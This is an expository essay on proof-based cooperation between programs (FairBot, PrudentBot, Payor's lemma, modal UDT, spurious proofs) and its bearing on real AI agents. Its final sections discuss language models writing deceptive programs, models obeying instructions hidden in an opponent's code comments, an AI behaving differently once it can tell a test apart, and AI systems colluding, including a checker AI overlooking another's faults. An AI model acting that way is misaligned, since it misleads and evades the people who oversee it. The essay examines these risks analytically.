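*Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski 2023) explains why Payor's lemma might still hold when □x means that x has a probability above some threshold c. Property 2 fails under this reading because each use of it can lower the threshold. For example, if "if a, then b" and a each have a probability above 0.9, b is guaranteed only a probability above 0.8. But Payor's proof applies property 2 only to line 1, which is certain, so a weaker rule is enough. Under this rule, if the system proves "if a, then b", it also proves that b is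 at least as probable as a. With that rule and a version of property 1, all six lines of the proof hold.

Demski was not sure that a system could consistently prove such rules about its own probabilities. Kumar claimed that it could, using the probabilistic logic from MIRI's first workshop, and applied the result to groups whose members have different thresholds. The argument relies on a sentence having probability 1 exactly when the system proves it. Demski objected in the comments that this is false, and gave as a counterexample the sentence L, "the probability of L is less than 1". If L's probability were below 1, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to L, which is a contradiction. L therefore has probability 1, although it is false and has no proof.

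Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was somewhat confused and that readers shouldn't take it literally, but stood by some of its intuitions. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma* still describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility. *Comparing Payor & Löb* raises a further problem that even a sound version would not solve. Critch's rule assumes that everyone already knows what counts as cooperation, and nobody has yet turned it into a general method for making decisions under uncertainty.

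The table compares the three methods, with unlimited proof search for the two that use proofs.

| | FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot | Payor-style agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | A sound proof system for which Löb's theorem holds | Random numbers, and an opponent that finishes when run | A sound proof system; the proof of cooperation needs only properties 1 and 2 |
| What it computes | Whether there is a proof that the others cooperate | The opponent's move, by running it | Whether there is a proof that provable cooperation by all would bring cooperation by all |
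| Can a defector exploit it? | No | Yes, with probability ε | No, if all members use the same system |
| Number of players | Any | Two, or more in the later versions | Any |

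## What the results show about decision theory

Cooperation between FairBots makes an old argument precise. In the 1960s, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who each know the other is rational should be able to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, later used the name *superrationality* for the idea that players who reason similarly should cooperate because they will choose alike. He thought the players only needed to know that they had similar mental abilities. Barasz and colleagues call that claim controversial and start from a stronger assumption, that each agent has some ability to predict the other's move.

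The argument from their results to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Agents that know each other's decision procedures can act on what they can prove about the links between their choices.
2. Some agents that do this cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit them.
3. Therefore superrationality has a precise form, and it works in at least one setting.

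The second premise needs the word "some" because acting on proofs doesn't guarantee cooperation. CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, but when two copies play each other, both find such a proof and defect.

Patrick LaVictoire told MIRI that modal combat is "a toy universe in which we can study concepts of advanced decision theory", and that superrationality works there. He took this as a hint that good communication can produce cooperation without the usual burdens of enforcement and punishment. Barasz and colleagues ask whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Barasz and colleagues claim to have shown that a better decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

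Ken Binmore, who had suggested in the 1980s that players exchange their code, thought a rational player must also be able to deal with opponents who reason differently. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares a player who can't do this to a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too. Binmore says rational behaviour includes "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". PrudentBot has this capacity, since it doesn't assume that its opponent resembles it and gets a payoff of 3 against CooperateBot. But Binmore also considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. Whether he was right depends partly on whether the question is about choosing a program or choosing a move.

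### Choosing a program and choosing a move

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges each action by its effects and treats whatever the action can't affect as fixed. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma the theory recommends D, because neither player's move affects the other's. In the game between programs, however, a causal decision theorist can submit FairBot, because the opposing program reads the submitted text and the choice of text therefore affects the opponent's move. Two FairBots are an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so explaining why a player would pick FairBot doesn't require superrationality.

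The disagreement returns once the programs are running. Both texts are then fixed, so neither program's move can change the other's. A program that applied causal decision theory at this point would return D against every opponent, like DefectBot, and would score 1 against FairBot. A causal decision theorist should therefore submit a program that doesn't use causal decision theory.

Critics of causal decision theory regard this as a defect, since a good theory shouldn't recommend replacing itself. Its defenders can reply that an agent can often benefit from committing in advance to an act that will be irrational when the time comes, because the reward is for the commitment. FairBot's score can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept the score but disagree about whether it is evidence that the move itself is rational.

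Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, side with the critics of causal reasoning. They consider an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. The two agents are causally separate, but they must logically make the same move. An agent that reasons causally considers changing its own move while its copy's move stays the same, which can't happen, and so it wrongly concludes that defecting is the best choice.

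*Notes on can you control the past* defends a similar view against the complaint that it involves magic, because if a distant copy of you writes whatever you write, you can apparently write on whiteboards light-years away. The reply is that this sounds odd only if "you" means a single physical instance of your algorithm. The algorithm may have many instances, and its output appears in all of them.

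That reply covers exact copies, but FairBot and PrudentBot are different algorithms and still cooperate. They rely on a provable link between their moves, which is a more general relation than identity. This link also answers one of Soares and Fallenstein's questions, whether an agent should treat the same algorithm in another programming language as a copy. FairBot needs only a proof that the other program cooperates, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein's harder question is about an opponent that makes the same choice only 98% of the time. A randomized version of FairBot can respond to a proof about probabilities, but someone who has only observed that another agent usually makes the same choice has no such proof.

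### Cooperation is possible but not compulsory

Rapoport's argument was supposed to show that rational players will cooperate. The results about programs don't show this, since two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, but it doesn't explain why anyone would submit a FairBot.

There is still a reason to prefer PrudentBot to DefectBot, since it does at least as well against all four standard agents and better against two. In a population of DefectBots and PrudentBots where a share p are PrudentBots, the PrudentBots average 1 + p and the DefectBots average 1. PrudentBots therefore have an advantage even when there are only a few of them, but a lone PrudentBot does no better than the DefectBots.

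LaVictoire compares modal combat to political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Those tournaments showed that tough but fair strategies could succeed, and suggested how evolution could favour reciprocal altruism. LaVictoire thinks modal combat can do the same for superrationality, with levels of deduction replacing the history of earlier rounds. He also sees an incentive for agents to be simple and easy to verify, since an agent gets cooperation only when others can prove what it will do.

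The comparison supports a claim about which programs tend to succeed in a given population, which is weaker than the claim that rationality requires cooperation. DefectBot scores 3 points against UnfairBot, which cooperates with agents that provably defect against it, so PrudentBot is not the better choice against every possible opponent.

### Agents that work out what to do

FairBot and PrudentBot do not use the payoffs. If only the payoff for mutual defection changed, to 5 each, two FairBots would still cooperate and get 2 each. Their programmers chose them because cooperation is good in the prisoner's dilemma, so one could say that the programmers, rather than the programs, did the decision theory.

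Proof-based versions of updateless decision theory aim to build that reasoning into the agent. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take action a, I get payoff u" and takes the action with the best proven payoff. This can fail even when the agent is choosing between 5 and 10 units of money.

The difficulty is again that an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true. A proof of such a statement is called *spurious*. It is valid, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent took the 10.

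Benja Fallenstein noticed this problem first, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The post describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the agent works out the situation for itself. This seems safe because the agent rejects invalid proofs.

Suppose a malicious program supplies the proofs, and let σ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The program searches for a proof of σ and gives the agent any proof it finds. If σ has a proof, the agent receives it and takes the 5. Both halves of σ are then true, the second because the agent doesn't take the 10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □σ → σ, and by Löb's theorem it proves σ. The program therefore finds a proof, and the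 agent takes the 5.

### How an agent can mislead itself

This can happen without a malicious program. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent that goes through the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose the agent first tries to prove a payoff of 5 for taking the 5 and a payoff of 0 for taking the 10, and let φ be "the agent takes the 5".

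| Line | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent records 5 for taking the 5. | This follows from the rules, and the agent tries 5 first. |
| 2 | If □φ, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10. | The agent can take only one. |
| 3 | If □φ, PA proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". | An "if" statement with a false first part is true. |
| 4 | If □φ, the agent records 0 for taking the 10. | The agent tries 0 first. |
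| 5 | □φ → φ | The agent prefers 5 to 0. |
| 6 | φ | Löb's theorem |

The agent therefore takes the 5, even though PA has proved nothing false. Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, here leads the agent to choose the worse of two simple options.

The argument depends on the agent knowing its own search order, because lines 1 and 4 require PA to prove which payoff the agent will find first. If the agent started with a payoff of 10 when searching for the payoff of taking the 10, it would record that payoff and take the 10.

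Vladimir Nesov's *chicken rule* blocks the argument at line 5. The rule is the first step in the model with a halting oracle, and it makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If PA proved that the agent takes the 5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, and the agent would then take the 10. So □φ implies that φ is false, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

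Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this simple kind must search in essentially one order, starting with the highest conceivable payoff for every action, to guarantee the best available payoff whatever the true payoffs are. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take an action, the agent would record the highest payoff for it. It would then have to choose an action with that record, and PA would have proved something false.

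Even so, Benson-Tilsen calls the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution". The agent protects itself from bad reasoning by deliberately limiting what it can know about itself, and it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem when they calculate what to expect from an action they are certain not to take, but the rule is hard to adapt to them. In the probabilistic logic from MIRI's first workshop, a rule that makes the agent immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0 may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal amount.

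### Modal updateless decision theory

Modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT, builds the cure into the order of its search.

```
ModalUDT(situation):
    for each payoff u, from highest to lowest:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "if I take a, I get u":
                return a
    return a default action
```

When offered 5 or 10, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 10. The rules imply "if I take the 10, I get 10", so it finds that proof and takes the 10. It could go wrong only if it first found a proof of "if I take the 5, I get 10". Since the 5 is worth 5, PA could prove this only if it also proved that the agent doesn't take the 5. But the agent would then take the 5, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that the optimality theorem for modal UDT should hold both for this version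 and for one with an explicit chicken rule.

Unlike FairBot, modal UDT can play any game that modal formulas can describe. Its results in the prisoner's dilemma follow from the chain of worlds. The table assumes that the agent considers C before D at each payoff and defaults to D.

| Opponent | Modal UDT's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
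| Its own copy | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 |

Modal UDT cooperates with its copy, as superrationality recommends. PA proves that two copies make the same move, and therefore that C yields 2 and D yields 1. If PA is sound, it proves no higher payoff for either move, so the agent cooperates. The program didn't need an explicit rule to cooperate with copies, which answers the complaint that the agents only follow their programmers' conclusions.

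The match with FairBot shows the limits of that answer.

| World | Modal UDT | FairBot | Modal UDT's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 2 |
| 1 | D | C | 3 |
| 2 | D | D | 1 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 |
| 4 and later | D | D | 1 |

At world 1, modal UDT has never defected at a lower world, so "if I defect, I get 3" counts as proved and modal UDT defects. FairBot cooperates only if modal UDT has cooperated at every lower world, so it defects from world 2 on. By world 4, every statement linking a move to a payoff has been false at some lower world, and modal UDT plays its default move. If the default were C, it would get 0. Giving modal UDT a stronger proof system only makes the same sequence happen later.

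FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Modal UDT doesn't provide such a proof because it keeps searching for a better outcome. This general method cooperates with a copy of itself but lacks the robust cooperation of FairBot and PrudentBot, which achieve it because people designed them for this game.

### Games with several good outcomes

In the two-move prisoner's dilemma, two cooperative agents have one obvious outcome to aim at, but many games have more than one. Suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose A or B. If both choose A, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If both choose B, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

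A program modelled on FairBot could look for a proof that its opponent plays A, and play A if it finds one. If it doesn't, it could do the same for B. If both programs start with A, they settle on A, and if both start with B, they settle on B. But suppose Row's program looks for A first and plays A if both searches fail, while Column's looks for B first and plays B if both fail.

| World | Row | Column |
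|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 and later | A | B |

Each program would match the other if it found the proof it needs, but neither does, so both get 0. They would have to look for the same outcome first, and their interests conflict over which one. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a problem of coordination or bargaining, which the theory doesn't explain how to solve.

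The same problem appears in the prisoner's dilemma if players can choose moves at random. Two pairs of programs can both be equilibria even though one gives each player a payoff of 2 and the other gives one player 1 and the other player 2.5. In larger groups, players can also form coalitions. Barasz and colleagues give the example of three agents who must divide a fixed prize and lose it unless a majority accepts some division. Any two can exclude the third, who can then offer one of them a better deal, and the agents can't determine which agreement to make just by reading one another's source code.

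Researchers had noticed this difficulty before the paper. In the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post describing the model with a halting oracle, one participant wrote of games with unequal payoffs that "we have no foothold at all". Superrationality relies on symmetry to select an outcome, so when the players' positions differ, something else has to select it.

### Does a proof show what would happen?

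All of these agents use proofs as a substitute for *counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would happen if an agent did something it may not do. Barasz and colleagues argue that provability gives "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". FairBot is a good case for this view partly because it only tries to prove what its opponent does, not what would follow from its own move. DIMCID does consider its own move. It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and a spurious proof makes it defect even against CooperateBot.

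Slepnev described the general problem with a joke. In a deterministic universe, if an agent doesn't take an action, it is true that taking it would have made Santa appear. The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving such statements, but it doesn't explain what distinguishes a silly counterfactual from a serious one.

To draw the distinction, one reader of his post proposed that an "if" statement is silly when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its first part or prove its second. The reply was that a small change to the formal system could make some proofs longer than others, and so make the test pick the wrong statements. Another suggestion was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that every action has some chance of happening. This would work with several copies of an agent only if their random choices were correlated, which is unrealistic in a prisoner's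 dilemma.

A later post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, gives a case where the proof-based approach goes wrong without any outside predictor. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so an agent that simply took action 1 would get 10, but this agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

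1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent".
2. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

Since PA can carry out this argument, it proves "if I take action 1, I get 0". This "if" statement is true and has a short proof, while PA has no proof that action 1 yields 10. According to the post, we should still trust the intuition that action 1 would not really lead to 0. The example therefore counts against a conjecture by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that proof lengths could identify the real counterfactuals.

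A stronger proof system would correct this agent's mistake, but the same mistake would recur in other problems. With PA+1, the agent would prove that action 1 yields 10 and take that action. Defenders of proof-based reasoning can point out that this fits the optimality theorem, which allows one to choose a strong enough system for each problem. But if action 1's payoff depended on the consistency of PA+1 instead, the agent with PA+1 would make the same mistake. Adding axioms does not explain what is wrong with the inference, which a theory of counterfactuals should do.

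Researchers who worked on these agents drew different lessons from them. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem, but they thought the work on robust cooperation suggested new approaches and were optimistic about further study. Benson-Tilsen was more doubtful about relying on deduction alone, because an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to severely limit its self-knowledge to choose well. Benson-Tilsen took this as a reason to study logical uncertainty, in which an agent can be unsure what a computation will output, including the computation that produces its own choice.

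## What the results show about real AI agents

People have drawn three claims about AI from this work: that advanced AI systems *could* cooperate without anyone to enforce their agreements if they can inspect each other, that they *would* do so, and that studying such agents helps make AI safe. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Who claimed what

Barasz and colleagues claimed only that cooperation is possible. Besides their caveats about perfect code exchange and long computations, they said the results have no direct implications for people, because reading each other's minds is only remotely like proving things about source code. They thought governments and corporations might be closer to their agents, but did not consider that application straightforward either. *Math for AI safety* is similarly cautious and calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

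None of the researchers predicted that AI systems will cooperate. LaVictoire came closest when he told MIRI that rational agents have incentives to be simple and verifiable. The benefit of being verifiable depends on how many other agents reward provable cooperation, as it does for PrudentBots among DefectBots. If a share s of the other agents reward it and the rest always defect, a FairBot with readable code averages s more than one that nobody can analyse. Making an agent readable is therefore worthwhile only if the developer gives up less than s to do it, and s is close to zero for the first developers who try.

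The claim about safety comes from MIRI's 2014 research agenda, and it doesn't depend on AI systems exchanging source code. Soares and Fallenstein were concerned that real agents must choose well when others act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of what they will do. They thought causal reasoning might be enough to build a system smarter than people, but that such a system could still choose badly in these situations, even with good goals. They saw robust cooperation as a clue to how to reason about such cases.

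MIRI researchers compared the state of the theory to that of chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position doesn't determine the next move the way a sum determines its answer. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build such a player, but the description gave later programmers the concepts they needed. The comparison is optimistic for modal agents, because practical chess programs approximate Shannon's search, but nobody has shown that any useful AI system approximates a FairBot.

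The agenda also leaves out program verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software. Soares and Fallenstein considered it crucial for very reliable programs, but an active community was already working on it, and they wanted to focus on neglected problems. Löbian cooperation between real programs would depend heavily on that community's methods.

### The conditions in practice

For two real AI systems to cooperate as FairBots do, each needs the other's source code and some assurance that the other actually runs it. They also need decision procedures that they can prove things about, a proof system they both accept, and enough computing time.

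Accurate code is available for some systems. The core of a language model is its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Some developers publish them and others keep them secret. But the weights are only part of the program, because a model's behaviour also depends on its operator's instructions, the tools it can use, the software around it and usually some random choices. Another system would need to know about all of these.

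It is harder to show that the displayed code is the code actually running. In the 2013 tournament the organiser ran every program, so nobody could submit one text and run another. When two companies' AI systems interact, there is no such organiser, so one company could display FairBot and run DefectBot. Some processors can sign a statement of what software they have loaded. This helps, but the other company has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

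Conditional cooperation can still work when agents can't be certain what code their opponents run. Suppose everyone displays FairBot's code, but a fraction r secretly run DefectBot. A real FairBot gets 2 from each honest opponent and 0 from each fraud, for an average of 2(1 − r). A player who openly submits DefectBot gets 1 from everyone. FairBot therefore does better as long as fewer than half its opponents are frauds, although the frauds can now exploit it.

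A shared proof system is the easiest condition to meet. FairBots only need a common core such as PA, and anyone can already use a proof checker such as Lean. According to *Math for AI safety*, the formalization by Duclaux and colleagues includes an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Computing time may not be a serious problem either for programs simple enough for such a pipeline, since checking a proof takes much less computation than searching for one.

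The two sides also need a formal definition of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program cooperates by returning C. If two AI systems agree to share a data centre fairly, someone has to define "fairly" in terms that a proof can refer to. A proof that a program returns C doesn't establish that the machines then carry out the action C was supposed to represent.

### Why weights are readable but hard to prove things about

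Present AI systems fall furthest short of the results' assumptions in their decision procedures. Most of the leading systems are neural networks. A network's weights count as code for FairBot's purposes, because a fixed procedure uses them to compute an output from an input, and PA can describe every step. If the network makes no random choices, PA can prove its output for any particular input, but the proof is usually little more than a record of the calculation.

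Löbian cooperation requires a more general fact about the program, that it cooperates if *any* suitable proof of its opponent's cooperation exists. Anyone can see this in FairBot's code, because one line tests for a proof and the next returns C. Suppose a developer instead trains a network to cooperate whenever it receives a valid proof that its opponent will. The network has no such line, and the same weights process every input, so the developer would have to show that they produce C for every valid proof the network might receive. A million successful tests don't prove this, and without such a proof the developer can't apply Löb's theorem.

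No one could check every input, because a model that reads 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. Researchers can prove some general facts about networks, such as that tiny changes to a particular image won't alter how a network classifies it. These methods are nowhere near able to prove how a large language model responds to every valid argument.

Lin and colleagues describe two more difficulties in having one network read another's weights directly. The first is size. A network may have billions of weights, so a network that reads them needs an enormous input layer. If two networks read each other, enlarging one gives the other more weights to read, so both must keep growing. The second is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two of a network's internal units, together with their connections, changes the list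 of weights but not the network's outputs. A single layer of 1,000 units can be arranged in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ equivalent ways, and a CliqueBot that compared weights would recognise only one of them.

Lin and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which, like Turing's result about whether programs stop, rules out a general method for predicting every program. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as FairBot. For a network with a limited input and a limited number of steps, checking every case would in principle predict its behavior, but there are too many cases to check.

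A programmer could avoid part of the problem by putting the network inside a short conventional program that makes the final choice. The network generates candidate proofs that the opponent will cooperate, and the outer program checks them and returns C if it finds a valid one. Otherwise, the outer program searches all proofs up to a length limit and returns D only if that search also fails. This is FairBot with a limit on proof length and a network that guides the search. If the network always stops within a fixed time, two such systems can provably cooperate, whatever their weights are.

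However, the proof covers only the choice that the outer program controls. If the network can also send messages, move money or edit the outer program, the other side has no proof of how the network will use those powers.

### The argument with MIRI's critics in 2013

MIRI (2014) published a transcript of its October 2013 conversation about strategy with three critics. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell called the meeting because he often agreed with the other two, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, that MIRI's strategy was bad. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had commented on drafts of the robust cooperation work, and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, spoke for MIRI. The prisoner's dilemma didn't come up, but the group spent a long time on whether proofs are the right tool for making AI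 safe.

Everyone agreed that a general AI would be far more complicated than any software that engineers had verified. In Amodei's summary, Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to try harder for formal guarantees, while Steinhardt saw it as a reason to think in more statistical terms.

Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees within their limits. If 1,000 random draws from a barrel all succeed, the next draw from that barrel will probably succeed too. But when an AI becomes much more capable, the situations it faces no longer come from the barrel that was tested. He imagined an AI that makes people happy only because it has no other way to make them smile. It passes 10,000 tests, then gains the power to produce smiling faces directly and stops making anyone happy.

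Steinhardt objected that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became very capable. Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about programmers misunderstanding the AI, not about the AI misunderstanding the world.

The same issue arises when one AI system has to decide whether to trust another. A network's cooperation in 10,000 matches is good evidence about how it will act in similar matches, but weaker evidence about a match with much higher stakes or one it can distinguish from a test. A proof about the code would cover those matches as well. But nobody can produce such a proof for a large network, so Steinhardt's doubts about relying on proofs for very complicated systems look reasonable.

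Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's own reasoning, above all about the parts that choose actions or rewrite its code, rather than about the whole world. He called first-order logic, the kind that PA uses, a bad fit for the environment. He was happy to include a statistically trained vision module. He said that if one part of a system only supplies proofs, it doesn't matter what produces them, unless it is something hostile that could escape and destroy the rest. In a FairBot that uses a network to suggest proofs, the network has this role.

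Steinhardt had thought that a safe AI would have to overcome the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of justifying a successor that reasons in an equally strong system. Yudkowsky told him it was not a big obstacle to AI and might never arise in the real theory. He valued the problem because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on and gave them a way into the subject of systems that reason about themselves. He thought it sad but plausible that the work would turn out to have taught nobody anything about that subject.

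One can defend modal agents in the same way, as an exercise that teaches researchers something even if no real system ever resembles them. This is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but it also makes the research hard to judge, because a failure to apply to real systems doesn't count against it.

Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire goals it doesn't know at the start. Yudkowsky was sceptical of people who hoped to avoid the fundamental problem with ad hoc fixes, and compared them to someone building a theorem-prover without understanding how an ideal one would work. Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems had to be solved, but thought researchers would do better on them once they had more advanced AI to experiment on, instead of "our current laboratory of pure theory". Near the end, he noted they hadn't yet discussed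 whether MIRI's research agenda was good. The conversation is therefore better evidence about the critics' general outlook than about their view of any particular result.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also argued about whether developers would make AI systems easy to understand, which affects LaVictoire's incentive. Yudkowsky thought developers first look for methods that work, then explain the internals if that is easy and use the system anyway if it is hard. Steinhardt thought performance and understanding advance together, since people have to debug what they build. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost, Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around".

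Steinhardt was right about the networks, and their success fits Yudkowsky's account of developers' priorities. Companies have built larger and larger networks without first being able to explain them. So far, the incentive to perform well has been stronger than the incentive to be verifiable.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Recent experiments avoid the problem of unreadable weights by having language models write ordinary programs, which other models can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models, with and without published weights, could predict and classify what programs would do. They also had models submit programs in two-player games and in evolving populations, and tracked how the programs changed when the games were repeated.

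Some of the resulting programs maximised their own payoff, some cooperated and some were deceptive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that these games are a workable setting for studying cooperation and steering models towards it. But deceptive programs appeared even though the code was open to inspection, which is a reason for caution.

Lin and colleagues developed a similar idea independently and acknowledge that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner were first. They use OpenAI's o4-mini model to write programs for two agents that take turns. On each turn, the model reads the partner's current program and writes a program in response. The researchers run the two programs together, and the model receives any error messages and a record of the play. Written feedback is then used to improve the instructions for its next attempt.

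They tried three games in which each player has three moves and both always receive the same payoff. The hardest is the climbing game.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome gives each player 11, but a player who aims for it loses 30 if the partner plays 2. Reading the partner's program removes that risk. The agents reached the best outcome immediately in this game and almost at once in the other two.

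The agents must have reached 11 partly because of their starting programs or the model's own understanding of the game, since replying well to the partner's code can also leave them at 7 each. If Row's program plays 2, Column's best reply is 2, and then neither can gain by changing alone. If Row starts with 3, Column replies with 2 and Row then switches to 2, so they again stay at 7 each.

The fourth task was a simulation in which two agents move around a grid and must act together to collect each piece of food. Individual runs came close to the best score found, about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. Some steps had no score because the program crashed. The method keeps the best pair of programs from the whole process, which here came from step 16. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't yet reliable.

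None of these tasks is a prisoner's dilemma, since neither agent gains by working against the other. The language model also reads the partner's program before play and treats it as fixed, and the programs themselves don't read each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to any program that ignores its opponent's code is to defect, so the same procedure would lead both agents to defect. Lin and colleagues describe their method as a search for program equilibria, but the cooperative equilibria in Tennenholtz's theory depend on programs that respond to changes in each other's code.

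*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) adapts the ordinary dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Players write their strategies in prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. The reasoning is that a program no longer needs to be executable if a language model is going to read it.

Cooperation in this line of work depends on informal reading, helped in Lin and colleagues' case by trial runs. Lin and colleagues say openly that they relaxed the requirement of proof and that their agents respond to what the other program seems to mean. This approach has a clear advantage over CliqueBot and even FairBot, because a language model can often recognise a cooperative program in an unfamiliar style, even if nobody has managed to prove anything about it.

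A language model that reads an opponent's code can misjudge it, and the opponent can try to mislead the model. A proof checker ignores a comment such as "this program always cooperates", but a language model may treat it as true, or even follow instructions hidden in a comment.

Informal reading also removes the guarantee that two FairBots won't both defect. If two language models each cooperate when they predict that the other will, they can both cooperate or both defect, because either prediction comes true if both models make it. Cooperation then depends on what the models learned in training, or on some shared custom. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by extending Löbian cooperation to probabilities, but they haven't yet produced a method that a language model could use.

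### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation between two programs can harm people who aren't playing. Suppose two shops each use a program to set prices, where C means keeping the price high and D means undercutting the other shop. The shops' profits can form the same prisoner's dilemma as before. Two FairBots would both keep their prices high, so customers would pay more than if the shops undercut each other.

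*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes the promise of the field as using transparent code to protect cooperation against either player's deviation. The same protection would make a cartel more stable. Ordinary cartels tend to break down because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others and courts won't enforce price-fixing agreements. Programs that can prove each other's cooperation don't need a court, and neither can secretly undercut the other.

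A similar risk arises when people use one AI system to check another's work. If the checker overlooks the other's faults in return for some benefit, the two systems are cooperating as measured by their own payoffs, but the people relying on the check lose. Making the systems more readable to each other could make such deals easier. Letting the people in charge read the systems too would help expose these deals, but a company can give its code to a partner without showing it to anyone else.
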